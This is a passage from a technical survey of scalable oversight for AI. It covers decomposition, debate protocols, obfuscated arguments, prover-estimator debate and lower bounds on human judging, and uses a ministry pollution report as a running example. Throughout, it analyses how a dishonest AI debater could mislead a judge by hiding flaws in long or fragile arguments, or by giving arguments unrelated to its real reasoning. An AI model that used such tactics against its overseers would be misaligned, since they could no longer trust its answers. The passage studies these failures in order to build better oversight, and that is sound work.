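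Splitting made no difference on three sets of questions about deception, in which people had to decide whether an AI in a conversation was behaving suspiciously. The model split up the topic of the conversation, such as gardening advice, and none of the resulting parts were about the AI's behaviour. People could therefore have answered every part perfectly without learning anything that would help them decide. A different instruction to the model might fix this failure, but someone would have to notice it first.

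*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger study with 416 raters and 3,957 items, including unsafe plans, deceptive conversations and factual claims. In one condition, Google's Gemini model split each item into parts and filled in the answers it was confident about, though raters could change them. The majority verdict of three raters was right 64.5% of the time, compared with 62.5% without help.

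This small improvement is the net result of two large changes in opposite directions. The raters' accuracy rose by 11.5 points where Gemini's own verdict was right, but fell from 36.2% to 21.8% where it was wrong. Unaided raters were right and Gemini wrong on about 13 of every 100 items, and with the divided task this dropped to about eight. The fall in accuracy matters more for oversight, because a judge improves on the model only by catching its mistakes. The study didn't assign the conditions in a way that would prove cause and effect, but a plausible explanation is that raters were mostly looking over Gemini's work, since on one set of questions it had already filled in 96% of the sub-answers.

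When a model splits a task, somebody also has to judge the split. Fact-checking systems that break a text into claims face the same problem. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) lists five requirements for a good split: verifiability, coherence, clarity, completeness and uniqueness. Three of its researchers applied these to splits of 25 AI-written texts without knowing which method had produced which split. All three agreed in 74% to 93% of cases, depending on the requirement. People can therefore judge splits fairly consistently when they can read the whole text. Completeness is harder to judge for a 120-page report, because the judge has to know what the report contains to see what the split left out.

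### Parts that remain hard and evidence that overlaps

Even a good split may leave some parts that are hard to judge. One part of the ministry's question is how much weight to give a study from a country with much dirtier air, and competent epidemiologists could disagree about it. Bowkis and colleagues note that the usual proposals assume a single person can settle each part correctly. They think decomposition still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they consider it an open question how often that is true of alignment research.

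They consider recombination the more serious problem. The arithmetic above applies to an argument that fails if any step is wrong. A safety assessment, or the ministry's case that pollution causes admissions, depends more on several pieces of evidence that support the same conclusion. Suppose there are five, each with a 20% chance of being misleading. If they are independent, the chance that all five mislead is 0.03%. If all five rely on the same badly placed air-quality stations, it can be as high as 20%. Even if each judge sees one piece and states its uncertainty correctly, a person who wrongly treats the pieces as independent when combining them will be far too confident.

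Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing methods cannot satisfactorily handle such overlaps, which may not show up when studies are compared two at a time. An AI could pick out a few key studies so that there is less to combine. The ministry would then have to trust the AI's choice, which moves the difficulty in the way the sceptic describes unless that choice is easier to check than the overlaps were.

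### Insights that do not divide

The deepest objection to decomposition is that some insights come only to a mind that holds many things at once. Yudkowsky gives the example of workers who know a day's worth of algebra and have to invent a method based on calculus. Wu and colleagues give a more everyday example, summarizing a novel chapter by chapter. The novel may build up love or resentment through dozens of small details, each too minor to appear in its chapter's summary, so the summary of the whole book, which is built from the chapter summaries, misses the main theme.

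The ministry's report could contain something similar. Suppose its analysis involved 12 choices, such as how to treat missing readings and which age groups to include, and each choice raised the estimate by 2%. An expert asked about any one of them would call it defensible. Together they raise the estimate by 27%, from about 3,300 to 4,200. None of the leaves is wrong, but none covers whether the choices all push the estimate in the same direction.

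Defenders of decomposition sometimes reply that long thought is already broken into parts, since a person who spends ten years on a hard problem works in short sessions and builds on notes from earlier ones. This is partly right, but that person also carries over much that isn't in the notes, including a sense of which ideas are promising. A team whose members see only their own sub-question has to write all of that down or do without it.

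A better reply is that the model that finds an insight and the judge who checks it don't have to work in the same way. Christiano and colleagues use the decomposition only to produce training data. The trained model may solve the problem by a different route and may learn to treat it as a whole, which they consider important because solving the parts separately can be very inefficient. The model could then find the insight in one piece while the judge checks it in parts. The proof of the Kepler conjecture shows that checking in parts can work, since computers verified it step by step without relying on a reader to follow the whole argument.

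The reply works only for insights that come with steps the judge can check. A proof consists of such steps, but an experienced epidemiologist may feel that results look too tidy without having any steps to show, at least until somebody works out what caused the feeling. A model that has learned to answer directly also no longer produces sub-answers, so the judge has to ask for an argument as well, and the model may construct one that has little to do with how it reached its answer. This doesn't matter for a proof, because its validity doesn't depend on how it was found. It matters more for a forecast, where the judge would like to know about the considerations the argument leaves out.

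The 12 choices fall somewhere in between. Once somebody points out that they might all bias the estimate in the same direction, the judge can check this in 12 small steps, changing one choice at a time and seeing how the estimate moves. The hard part is thinking to check, and the model that made the choices may be the only one that has had access to all of them together. Splitting the task gives that model no incentive to mention the possible bias. Debate gives a second model an incentive to raise it, and can also be used to choose which part to check.

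## Debate and arguments too long to refute

In a debate, the opponent chooses which of the report's 2,000 steps the judge should check. How much work this saves depends on how hard it is for the opponent to choose the right step. Theorists have studied this question since 2018, and each main result after the first fixes a weakness in an earlier one.

### One path through a tree of claims

Complexity theory sorts questions by the time and memory needed to answer them. The class NP contains yes-or-no questions where every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check quickly, such as whether a network has a round trip that visits every junction once. The class PSPACE contains questions that a computer can answer with modest memory, however long it takes. "Quickly" and "modest" mean that the time or memory needed grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as its square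 or cube.

One problem in PSPACE is deciding whether the first player can force a win in a board game with a limited number of moves. A computer may have to try every reply to every move, which could take longer than the age of the universe, but it needs to remember only one line of play at a time. PSPACE includes all of NP and almost certainly much more.

A judge who reads one model's argument can settle questions in NP. In 2018, Irving and colleagues showed that two debaters can extend the judge's reach to PSPACE. Once an opponent may reply, the first debater needs a statement x that the judge will accept whatever the reply y is. If H stands for the judge's verdict on question q, the condition is

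∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

which means that for some x and every y, the judge accepts. Further turns add further layers of "for some" and "for every". By a standard theorem, every PSPACE question takes this form if the debate has enough turns, and the number of turns grows only modestly with the length of the question. If both debaters play perfectly, the first one wins exactly when the answer is yes.

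Suppose the ministry's data set has two million rows, and the debaters disagree about how many record admissions that air pollution could affect. The first debater says 140,000, with 80,000 in the first million rows and 60,000 in the second. The judge checks the addition. If the total is wrong, at least one of the two smaller counts is also wrong, so the opponent picks a wrong one and the first debater has to split it again. After 21 splits only one row is left, and the judge looks at it. The first debater then has to defend a false statement about a single hospital stay, unless the original total was right, in which case the debater can give correct counts at every split and the opponent cannot win. Irving and colleagues describe the same method for counting prime numbers.

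One path through the data is evidence about the other rows mainly because a capable opponent would have led the judge to a false count if there had been one. The judge has much less work to do, since he or she does 21 additions and reads one row instead of reading two million.

Amplification can also reach PSPACE in theory, but a person, or a model imitating one, has to think of the right sub-questions. In a debate, the opponent does this. In Irving and colleagues' example of choosing a holiday destination, the first debater names a place and the opponent wins by naming a better one, so a single exchange is enough if the judge can compare two places. With 1,000 possible destinations, amplification would need about ten levels of sub-questions.

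The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. In the counting example, the opponent may have to count all two million rows to know which half is wrong. A computer can do that easily, but finding the error would be infeasible for some questions in PSPACE. Irving and colleagues called their complexity results analogies and did not expect practical models to handle all of PSPACE. They also left a gap for processes that involve chance. A dishonest debater who simulates a year of air pollution could choose weather that is plausible on each day but extremely unlikely over the whole year, so the judge would find nothing wrong with any single day.

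### A flaw that neither debater can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes what happened when people debated physics questions under rules based on the 2018 proposal. The researchers found ways around several early problems. For example, when debaters exploited ambiguous wording, the researchers introduced cross-examination, in which the opponent questions a copy of the debater that hasn't seen the later discussion. But they could not solve the problem of what they called obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater could often construct an argument that was wrong somewhere, although neither debater could say where.

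Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a very large product of two primes. A quick test shows that it has factors, but there is no publicly known practical way to find them. To argue that it has none, a dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that there is no prime factor below X and none above X. The honest opponent knows that at least one of these claims is false, but can't reliably tell which without factoring the number.

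Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would defeat debate, because an honest debater might convince the judge that failing to find a factor proves very little. But they also give a more general method. To defend a false claim F, a debater chooses a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, then asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these assertions is false. If A is false, "if A, then F" is automatically true, and if A is true, "if A, then F" is false because F is false. The debater can split each assertion in the same way. After ten rounds there are 1,024 assertions, one of them false, and nobody can pick it out with better than random odds.

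Suppose both debaters know that the ministry's figure of 4,200 is too high, because neighbouring countries with the same limit saw much smaller effects, but neither knows which of the 2,000 steps is wrong. The honest opponent can say only that each step has a small chance of being the faulty one. A dishonest opponent could say the same about a sound report. Almost any step the judge checks will be right in either case, so the judge cannot tell the flawed report from the sound one. The honest opponent could present the comparison with the neighbours as a separate argument, but the dishonest debater could reply that it must contain an error somewhere too.

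The judge still has little to do, but the honest debater now has to find the flaw in the argument, which can be harder than answering the original question. If the debaters have realistic computing power, debate is guaranteed to work only for problems in MA, rather than all of PSPACE. MA is a class similar to NP in which the judge may use random checks and has a small chance of error. Barnes and Christiano concluded that, in practice, a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search for flaws or robust enough that a few flaws would not make it wrong. Amplification has the same weakness when it splits a question into smaller ones and the model cannot answer some of them.

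In the discussion of the post, a reader suggested that an honest debater could argue that the opponent's argument is obfuscated. The reply was that the debater's reasons may be hard to justify to a judge. For example, someone who has solved many physics problems may sense that one approach will get messy without being able to prove it. Experts often have good reason to be confident in an answer even when they can't write down an argument that a layperson could check.

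Barnes and Christiano believed they could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they had been studying. Honest arguments were not obviously different from obfuscated ones. Two honest arguments, less than half spelled out, already contained about 30 claims each, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to side with the honest debater. However, nobody had systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws in the dishonest arguments.

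### Writing out every step

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, avoid obfuscated arguments by making the first debater write everything down. Their basic protocol has three steps:

1. The first debater writes out every step of the task and, wherever the task calls for human judgement, predicts what a person would say.
2. The opponent points to a step and says that it is wrong.
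3. The judge checks only that step, which takes at most one human judgement.

A flaw can no longer go unnoticed, because the honest opponent can check every step. For a task with T steps, the honest debater's work grows in proportion to T log T, even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power. A million steps would require about 20 million units of work, up to a constant factor, but still only one human judgement. The net gain is therefore large for tasks that meet the protocol's conditions, unless computation is very expensive compared with people's time.

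People disagree, so one verdict may not be enough. In the researchers' example, a model reviews studies on caffeine and learning and has to leave out those with clear flaws. The first debater estimates how likely a person is to call a study flawed, say 75%. If the opponent disputes the estimate, a panel looks at the study, and the first debater wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75%. Whenever the task calls for a random outcome, both debaters contribute to the draw, so neither can choose the result. This largely solves the problem of handling chance, which the 2018 protocol left open.

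The size of the panel depends on how sensitive the conclusion is to people's judgements. If a shift of one percentage point in those judgements can change the probability of the final answer by at most K points, the number of human answers needed grows with K², but not with the length of the task. For a million steps, the protocol saves human work only if K is far below 1,000. Because the constants are large, the published protocol would need something like 20 million answers to settle one dispute even with K = 1. The theorem is therefore a guide to how the number of answers grows, but not to how many a real debate would need.

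The protocol achieves these reductions but handles fewer problems. It requires a complete argument that people could check and that a debater can write out in full. The debaters also have to predict human judgement very accurately on any question, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede may be too much to require.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains why a complete argument may be far too long. During training, a model may learn shortcuts that let it solve a problem in far fewer steps than a person would need to follow the solution. If the model takes 1,000 steps, and each corresponds to 1,000 steps that a person can check, the full argument has a million steps. The first debater could instead write out only the 1,000 shortcuts and then expand one chosen by the opponent, for a total of 2,000 steps. But the opponent would have to know which shortcut was wrong before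 seeing the details, so a dishonest debater could again rely on steps that neither debater can judge.

### Estimating instead of refuting

Prover-estimator debate allows the first debater to expand only part of the argument and no longer requires the opponent to find the flaw. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, explained the idea, but the main theorem in the first version of the underlying paper contained an error. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, corrected it. The debaters have different jobs. One, the prover, breaks the argument into parts, and the other, the estimator, says how likely each part is to be true:

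1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes.
2. The prover says whether this probability is too high, too low or about right, then splits the claim into a few subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
4. The scoring rule compares the estimator's earlier probability with the one that the new estimates imply. If the earlier one was wrong in the direction the prover named, the prover gains points in proportion to the difference. If it was wrong in the other direction, the prover loses points. Whatever the prover gains, the estimator loses.
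5. The prover picks one subclaim, and the debaters repeat steps 2 to 4 for it. At the lowest level, a person's verdict takes the place of the new estimates.

Suppose a dishonest prover splits a false claim into ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. The estimator can say that exactly one is false and that each has a 10% chance of being it. The subclaim the prover picks will probably be true, so the estimator will be off by only ten percentage points. If the prover repeats this one level down, the error shrinks to about one point, so a prover who doesn't know where the flaw is gains very little by hiding it.

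The honest side therefore no longer has to find the flaw, regardless of how fragile the prover's argument is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any dishonest prover, some estimator can keep the prover's average gain small with a limited amount of extra computation. But that limit contains the factor q × 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims. The factor is 128 for two subclaims and about 11 billion for ten, so the guarantee is practical only when a claim is split into a few subclaims.

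The proof shows that a suitable estimator exists, but the procedure for constructing it uses the correct answers, which nobody has for the questions that matter. Some of the difficulty has moved from finding flaws during a debate to training a well-calibrated estimator. Experiments are needed to find out whether ordinary training can produce one.

### Why the argument has to be stable

An estimator can also use low probabilities against a true claim. Suppose the claim depends on ten subclaims, all true. A dishonest estimator can say that exactly one is false and that each has a 10% chance of being the false one. The prover knows this is wrong but can pick only one subclaim, which exposes an error of only ten percentage points, even though the estimator was completely wrong about the whole claim. After another split of the same kind, the prover can expose an error of only one point.

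An honest prover therefore needs a stable decomposition, in which small errors in the subclaims cannot add up to a large error in the conclusion. If each subclaim has at most a chance ε of being wrong, then

chance that the conclusion is wrong ≤ ρ × ε.

This must hold no matter which errors occur together. The smallest ρ for which it holds is the argument's fractional block sensitivity, and a higher value means a more fragile argument. The scoring rule multiplies the stakes by ρ each round, so that exposing an error late in the debate makes up for earlier losses.

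With d levels of splitting, a developer needs on the order of ρᵈ debates to get a useful training signal. If the opponent simply picked subclaims at random, it would take about qᵈ. The difference can be large even for a claim that rests on only nine studies:

| What the claim requires | Wrong studies needed to overturn it | ρ | ρ⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine studies are sound | 1 | 9 | 59,049 |
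| A majority support it, and five do | 1 | 5 | 3,125 |
| A majority support it, and six do | 2 | 3 | 243 |
| A majority support it, and all nine do | 5 | 1.8 | 19 |

In the first row, the protocol does no better than picking at random. A long mathematical proof is an example, because one wrong step invalidates it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could give machine-checkable proofs for mathematical subclaims and use the protocol for the rest. When evidence accumulates from many sources, as in the last two rows, the work can fall by a factor of hundreds or thousands.

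If an honest prover can find only fragile arguments, the protocol rejects them because it cannot distinguish them from obfuscated ones. It loses some true answers but doesn't start rewarding false ones. The protocol needs more assumptions to be useful than to be safe, because the honest prover must also know the answers to all the subclaims.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, show that a similar kind of stability can make the second debater unnecessary. Earlier work had proved that no protocol with a single model can efficiently verify every task that relies on human judgement. If one wrong judgement can change the result, the judge has to check them all. But if the result stays the same even when 1% of the judgements are wrong, the most efficient protocol in the paper has the judge check on the order of 100 judgements, however many the task involves. Chen and colleagues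 no longer need two evenly matched debaters, but they have to assume that a cheating model has limited computing power.

It isn't clear how many true claims have stable arguments. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) write that one way an argument can be stable is by resting on enough independent pieces of evidence, but they ask whether a human judge can tell when evidence is independent. For example, an argument can look stable when it isn't if the studies behind it all use data from the same badly placed air-quality stations.

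Barnes praised the mathematics in a comment on that account, but did not think it should change people's views much on whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. The question in 2020 was how to tell long honest arguments from dishonest ones, and a judge could always have stayed safe by rejecting both. Barnes saw some hope that the honest debaters in the physics experiments could have built more stable arguments from more independent lines of evidence. That would probably not work for a model that has learned to translate a language without being shown any translations. Such a model may translate a sentence correctly but have no compact, stable argument to offer a judge. Irving agreed with Barnes's assessment.

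### A guarantee that holds on average

The 2026 theorem concerns the prover's average score over many questions. On any one question, the score is only loosely related to whether the answer is true. A loose relation can be enough for training, because a prover that often lies will score worse over time, but the ministry can't rely on it to judge whether its one report is sound.

The theorem also relies on a weaker kind of equilibrium than the earlier protocols do. In the 2023 protocol, the same honest strategy wins whatever the other side does. Prover-estimator debate has a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the prover commits to a strategy first and the estimator then chooses the best response. For every dishonest prover there is an estimator that keeps the prover's gains small, but each prover may require a different estimator, because the proof constructs the estimator by repeatedly playing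 that particular prover against itself. A developer would have to keep updating the estimator's training as the prover changes.

The theorem's conditions are also strict. For ρ = 3, five levels of splitting and a target of more than 95% correct answers, the decomposition must be stable and the prover must know all the sub-answers. Each condition can fail on at most one question in 72,900. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) has since provided a guarantee for every individual question and the stronger kind of equilibrium for the same class of problems, along with a matching lower bound on the work required.

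### What a protocol cannot take over

All of this assumes that the debaters are evenly matched. A reader of the 2025 account asked what happens if the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator doesn't. Irving replied that a prover that is a stronger or very different model will probably find arguments the estimator can't defend against. For the guarantee to hold, the estimator has to know what the prover knows. His solution is to use similar models for both roles and let the estimator see the prover's context or internal reasoning. The gap between the debaters is much easier to close than the gap between the AI and the judge, because a developer can run two copies of one model but can't make a person as capable as the model.

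Another reader asked about judges who are biased in a consistent direction. Irving answered by describing debate as a faster way to evaluate a huge computation. In principle, people could follow every branch of the argument and judge every leaf. Debate follows one branch and is supposed to train models to give the answer that the full process would have given, apart from small errors. This raises two questions, whether the full process is safe even with such errors and whether training actually produces the answers it would give. Systematic human error can make the full process go wrong regardless of how well training works.

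Irving thought that better protocols might "shift some of the load" from the full process to the protocol by tolerating certain kinds of systematic error. The protocols described here generally do not. If everyone at the ministry counts a transfer between hospitals as a new admission, checking all two million rows gives the wrong total. A perfectly played debate looks at only one row, but at best it reaches the same wrong total.

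## How much human checking a debate can save at best

A debate can spare the judge most of the checking, but only for some arguments. In October 2026, Li and colleagues calculated how many human judgements are enough to catch a false claim when an argument splits into parts. They also proved that no method in a very general class can do this with far fewer. Both numbers depend on ρ, the argument's fractional block sensitivity, which measures how fragile the argument is.

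### A debate in which the opponent samples

Suppose the ministry's report claims that hospital admissions fall by about 1% when the concentration of fine particles drops by one unit. Everyone agrees to accept this if a majority of 99 studies are sound and support it. The debater who defends the claim is called Alice, and the opponent is called Bob. The debate runs as follows:

1. Alice says whether the claim is true.
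2. Alice splits the claim into parts, here one for each study, and says which parts are true. Under a rule for combining answers that everybody accepted beforehand, these answers must lead to Alice's answer on the whole claim. If they don't, Alice loses.
3. Bob calculates ρ for Alice's answers. If ρ is above an agreed limit, Alice loses for relying on too fragile an argument.
4. Otherwise, Bob picks one part at random, using probabilities that come out of the same calculation, and Alice has to defend the answer given for that part.
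5. The debaters repeat steps 2 to 4 until they reach a leaf. A person judges the leaf, and Alice wins if the person gives the same answer.

Suppose Alice says that 66 of the 99 studies support the claim, but at most 49 do. Then Alice is wrong about at least 17 of the 66, so Bob has at least a 26% chance of finding an error by picking one of the 66 at random. If Alice says that only 50 studies support the claim, one error is enough to overturn the majority, and Bob's chance of finding it can be as low as 2%. With a limit of 4 on ρ, Alice loses at step 3 even if the count of 50 is correct, so the protocol can't confirm a narrow majority.

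Bob needs to know only the rule for combining answers and what Alice has said, not which studies are wrong, so a short program could play him. This avoids the problem of obfuscated arguments, and the debaters don't need to be evenly matched. Unlike the estimator in prover-estimator debate, Bob can also use the same strategy whatever Alice does.

Alice's job is as hard as the prover's was, because even an honest Alice must find a split that isn't fragile and know the answers to all of its parts. Someone must also confirm that each split is valid, meaning that correct answers to the parts would give the correct answer to the whole. Li and colleagues assume that people can verify this easily.

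### How to calculate ρ

Call a set of parts a flipping set if reversing Alice's answers to all of them would change the overall answer. When Alice calls 66 of 99 parts true, any 17 of those 66 form a flipping set. To find ρ, give each flipping set B a weight w(B) of zero or more. A part may belong to many flipping sets, but the weights of those sets may add up to at most 1. The largest total weight that this allows is ρ:

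ρ = max Σ w(B) over all flipping sets B, where Σ w(B) over the sets containing part i is at most 1, for every part i.

The total can be large when many small flipping sets have little overlap. So ρ is high when there are many separate ways for a few errors to overturn the conclusion.

This calculation is a linear program, which means that it maximises a sum subject to limits on other sums. Every linear program has a counterpart, called its dual, that gives the same value. Here the dual puts a weight t(i) of zero or more on each part and requires every flipping set to contain a total weight of at least 1. The smallest total weight that achieves this is also ρ:

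ρ = min Σ t(i) over all parts i, where Σ t(i) over the parts in B is at least 1, for every flipping set B.

Bob picks part i with probability t(i)/ρ. In the example, each of the 66 parts that Alice calls true has a weight of 1/17, and the other parts have a weight of 0. Any flipping set contains at least 17 of the 66, so its weight is at least 1. The total weight, ρ, is 66/17, or about 3.88, which Li and colleagues round to 4. If all 99 parts have to be true, each part is a flipping set on its own and needs a weight of 1, so ρ is 99.

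A majority vote is easy to analyse because every part counts equally. An arbitrary rule for 99 parts could have too many flipping sets for any computer to list, so in practice the agreed rule has to be simple.

### Why repeated debates catch a false claim

Suppose Alice's answer to the original question is false. Correct answers to the parts would give the correct overall answer, so Alice must have answered some parts wrongly. Reversing exactly those answers would change the result, so the wrongly answered parts are a flipping set. Their weights add up to at least 1 out of a total of ρ, so Bob picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ.

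Alice then has to defend another false answer one level down, where the same reasoning applies. After d levels, Alice has lost or faces the judge with a false answer with a probability of at least 1/ρᵈ. A single debate will usually miss the error, so the developer has to repeat it. The chance that n debates catch a false claim is at least

1 − (1 − 1/ρᵈ)ⁿ.

An honest Alice who meets the conditions wins every time, so repeating the debate won't cause a true claim to be rejected as long as the judge makes no mistakes.

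The table below applies this to a claim that splits into 99 parts at each of three levels, giving 970,299 leaves. Each debate ends in one human judgement. The last column previews the lower bound, which is discussed later.

| What Alice says | ρ | ρ³ | Debates for a 95% chance of catching a false claim | Fewest judgements possible at 5% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A majority is needed, and all 99 parts are true | 1.98 | 7.8 | 22 | 7 |
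| A majority is needed, and 66 parts are true | 3.88 | 58.5 | 174 | 53 |
| A majority is needed, and 50 parts are true | 50 | 125,000 | about 374,000 | 112,500 |
| All 99 parts are needed, and all are true | 99 | 970,299 | about 2.9 million | 873,270 |

With ρ rounded to 4, the second row would have a 1 in 64 chance per debate, 191 debates and a minimum of 58 judgements.

At 15 minutes per judgement, the 174 judgements in the second row take about 44 hours, whereas judging every leaf would take one person about 138 years of full-time work. The AIs also do less work than going through the whole tree would require if Alice can answer each part directly. One debate then takes 297 sub-answers, so 174 debates take fewer than 52,000, and Bob only has to do some arithmetic. These reductions in human and AI work are further evidence against the strong reading of the sceptic's slogan, that total difficulty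 never falls. They hold only where Alice has a suitable argument and knows the answers.

The count of 174 does not include any time people spend confirming the splits. With three splits per debate, this could require up to 522 more checks, although Alice could reduce that number by reusing the first split each time.

There is no saving in the last row. Random sampling is worse than checking each leaf once, because Bob can pick the same leaf twice. The same is true when Alice claims that 50 parts are true, since the judge could check the 125,000 leaves on which her case depends.

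A single fragile level can greatly increase the number of human judgements a debate needs. Suppose the original claim needs all 99 of its parts, but each claim below it needs only a majority of its parts and has 66 claimed true. The factors for the three levels multiply to 99 × 3.88 × 3.88, or about 1,490, and a 95% chance of catching a false claim then takes about 4,470 judgements instead of 174. Adding levels also increases the number. With five levels and a ρ of 3.88 at each, it is about 2,600, which is far fewer than the 9.5 billion leaves but still a lot of expert time for one claim.

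### Why no method can do much better

For the claim in the second row to be false, 17 of the 66 parts at the top must be wrong. Each of those 17 requires 17 wrong parts on the next level, and each of those parts requires 17 wrong leaves. That makes 4,913 wrong leaves among the 287,496 on which Alice's case depends, or one in 58.5. A judge who looks at only ten leaves will probably see no wrong ones, however cleverly the judge chooses.

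Li and colleagues prove this for every split and every way of choosing leaves. They give the judge an honest Bob and a view of the entire tree, which can only make the task easier, and treat the two as a single checker who may ask for up to m human judgements. If the human answers make the claim true, the weights w(B) imply that there is a set of leaves where reversing the answers would make the claim false, but where the checker is unlikely to look. The probability that the checker looks at even one leaf in the set is at most m/ρᵈ. The checker can't detect the reversal without looking at one of these leaves, so reversing the answers changes the probability that the checker accepts the claim by at most m/ρᵈ.

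A checker with an error rate of ε has to accept the true claim with a probability of at least 1 − ε and the false one with a probability of at most ε. The difference is at least 1 − 2ε, so

m ≥ (1 − 2ε) × ρᵈ.

For the second row and an error rate of 5%, this gives at least 53 judgements. The debate needs 174, so a better protocol could reduce that number by a factor of about three at most.

This supports the weak reading of the slogan, that some of the judge's work can never be removed. But the four arguments in the table have the same number of leaves, and the minimum number of judgements ranges from 7 to 873,270. The judge's remaining work depends on the argument's fragility rather than its size, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the amount of difficulty is fixed.

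### What the lower bound takes for granted

The bound counts the human judgements that Bob and the judge obtain together, so it isn't quite a limit on human time. Doubly-efficient debate, in which the first debater writes out every step, could settle the same claim with one human judgement, but the debaters would have to work through the whole tree and predict the human answer at every leaf. A computer could manage 970,299 leaves, but not the roughly 90 quintillion in a tree with ten levels. Where the tree is small enough, the difficulty moves from the judge to the debaters, who must do the computation and predict the human answers accurately.

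The bound also assumes that human judgement is a black box, so the only way to learn what a person would say about a leaf is to ask. When the judge is a computer program, classical proof systems can do much better by using its code. Li and colleagues consider it implausible that anyone could do the same with human judgement, but they still see relaxing this assumption somewhat as one way past the bound. They also ask whether a Bob who can solve the same problems as Alice could provide another.

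The bound also requires every leaf to be a different question. If all 99 parts of a claim came down to the same question, one judgement would settle them all. Thousands of rows in the ministry's data may depend on whether a transfer between hospitals counts as a new admission, and one ruling could settle that for all of them. The true minimum for such data may be far below what the formula gives.

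The most doubtful premise is that the human answers are correct. If the judge gets one leaf in 100 wrong at random, an honest Alice has about a 17% chance of winning all 174 debates. A developer could allow Alice a few losses, but would then need roughly 700 judgements to keep the chance of accepting a false claim and the chance of rejecting a true one at about 5% each. If the judge makes the same mistake every time, as with the transfers, running more debates doesn't help.

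Zhang and colleagues drop this premise and treat the judge's error rate as one of the inputs. Splitting a review into smaller checks makes each one easier but leaves less effort for each. In one example, the judge has to verify the product of two large tables of numbers. Five small random checks meet the targets for both kinds of error, while recalculating the whole product with the same total effort does not. But the researchers assumed, rather than measured, how demanding each check is. Their simulations also used only language models, so the results don't show how reliable people would be.

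### How much of a debate the judge has to read

If Bob can always find the faulty step, the judge needs to see remarkably little. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, counted how many bits, single yes-or-no symbols, a judge has to read from the debate and the original data. As in doubly-efficient debate, Alice writes out every step of a calculation and Bob gives the location of a wrong one. The judge reads the location, Alice's result for that step and the two values that went into it. For a calculation with s steps, this takes

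log₂(s) + 3 bits.

A million steps require about 23 bits, 20 of which only specify where the judge should look. For any problem that debate can solve efficiently in the original 2018 setting, the number of bits needed grows only with the logarithm of the input's length.

Human checking also has a lower bound. If the answer depends on all n bits of data, the judge has to read at least log₂(n) bits, and choosing at random what to read saves at most about three bits. If each of the ministry's two million rows holds a single yes or no, the minimum is 21 bits. This again supports the weak reading, but the checking that can't be removed is trivial.

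A sceptic would point out that the protocol requires debaters with unlimited computing power, so Bob finds the error however hard it is to find. The result alone therefore doesn't refute the strong reading, because it puts no limit on how much work the debaters take over. We also learn little from it about how much effort human judgement takes, since the judge only compares symbols and applies a simple logical rule. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the numbers stay this low when the debaters have limited computing power or the judge has to consult people's values.

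A sceptic would struggle to prove a much higher minimum in this setting. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that if a problem whose solutions are easy to check needed even log₂(n) + 6 bits, solving it would take a circuit of at least 8n basic logical operations. The best such proof they cite shows a minimum of only about 5n operations, and improving on it is a long-standing problem in complexity theory.

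### Checking a single model

If a program can play Bob, does the judge need a second model at all? Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024), in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*, proved that one model cannot give every fragile task a short, easily checked proof, even if the judge can question the model and the model has limited computing power. Their proof uses a random function as the black-box source of answers, but that source could equally stand for a database or a person.

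The protocols of Chen and colleagues avoid this by requiring a robust result, which stays the same even if a share ε of the answers is wrong. In their most efficient protocol for robust results, the model lists every question and answer and sends the judge a short digital fingerprint of the list, which keeps the model from changing it later. The model then uses standard cryptography to prove that the conclusion follows from the list. The judge picks entries at random and puts those questions to a person. If a false conclusion requires more than 1% of the answers to be wrong, 200 checks miss every wrong answer at most about 13% of the time, and 299 checks do so less than 5% of the time.

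This debate saves human checking for the same reason as the sampling debate, which is that a false conclusion needs many false answers. But Chen and colleagues sample all entries evenly, whereas Bob ignores the parts that would not help to overturn the claim. For the tree with 66 of 99 parts claimed true, sampling evenly would take about 590 judgements instead of 174. The model would also have to answer the questions at all 970,299 leaves in advance.

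Chen and colleagues suggest that redundancy could make many tasks robust, such as by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. This protects against careless judges but not necessarily against a dishonest model. If all 99 parts must be true and one person judges each, the model has to falsify one answer in 99, or about 1%. If three people judge each part, it has to falsify two in 297, or about 0.7%, which makes the false answers harder to find by random sampling. The ministry would need separate lines of evidence for its conclusion rather than more opinions about each step of one line.

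They also show that less checking can be enough if the source of answers is not a complete black box. If its answers follow a low-degree polynomial, a formula that uses only limited powers of its inputs, then a list with even one false answer gives the wrong value at almost every point of the formula. Checking one random point is then enough, even for a fragile result. A database can be converted into this form, but nobody has shown that human judgement fits it. The example shows that the minimum of ρᵈ judgements depends on treating the source as a black box and is not a general law about checking.

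Developers can also replace the cryptography with their existing control over the model's state. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026), the judge saves the model's state and restores it before each question, so the model can't adapt an answer to questions the judge has asked since the save. This guarantee holds even if the model has unlimited computing power, but it fails if the model can store information somewhere the judge doesn't reset.

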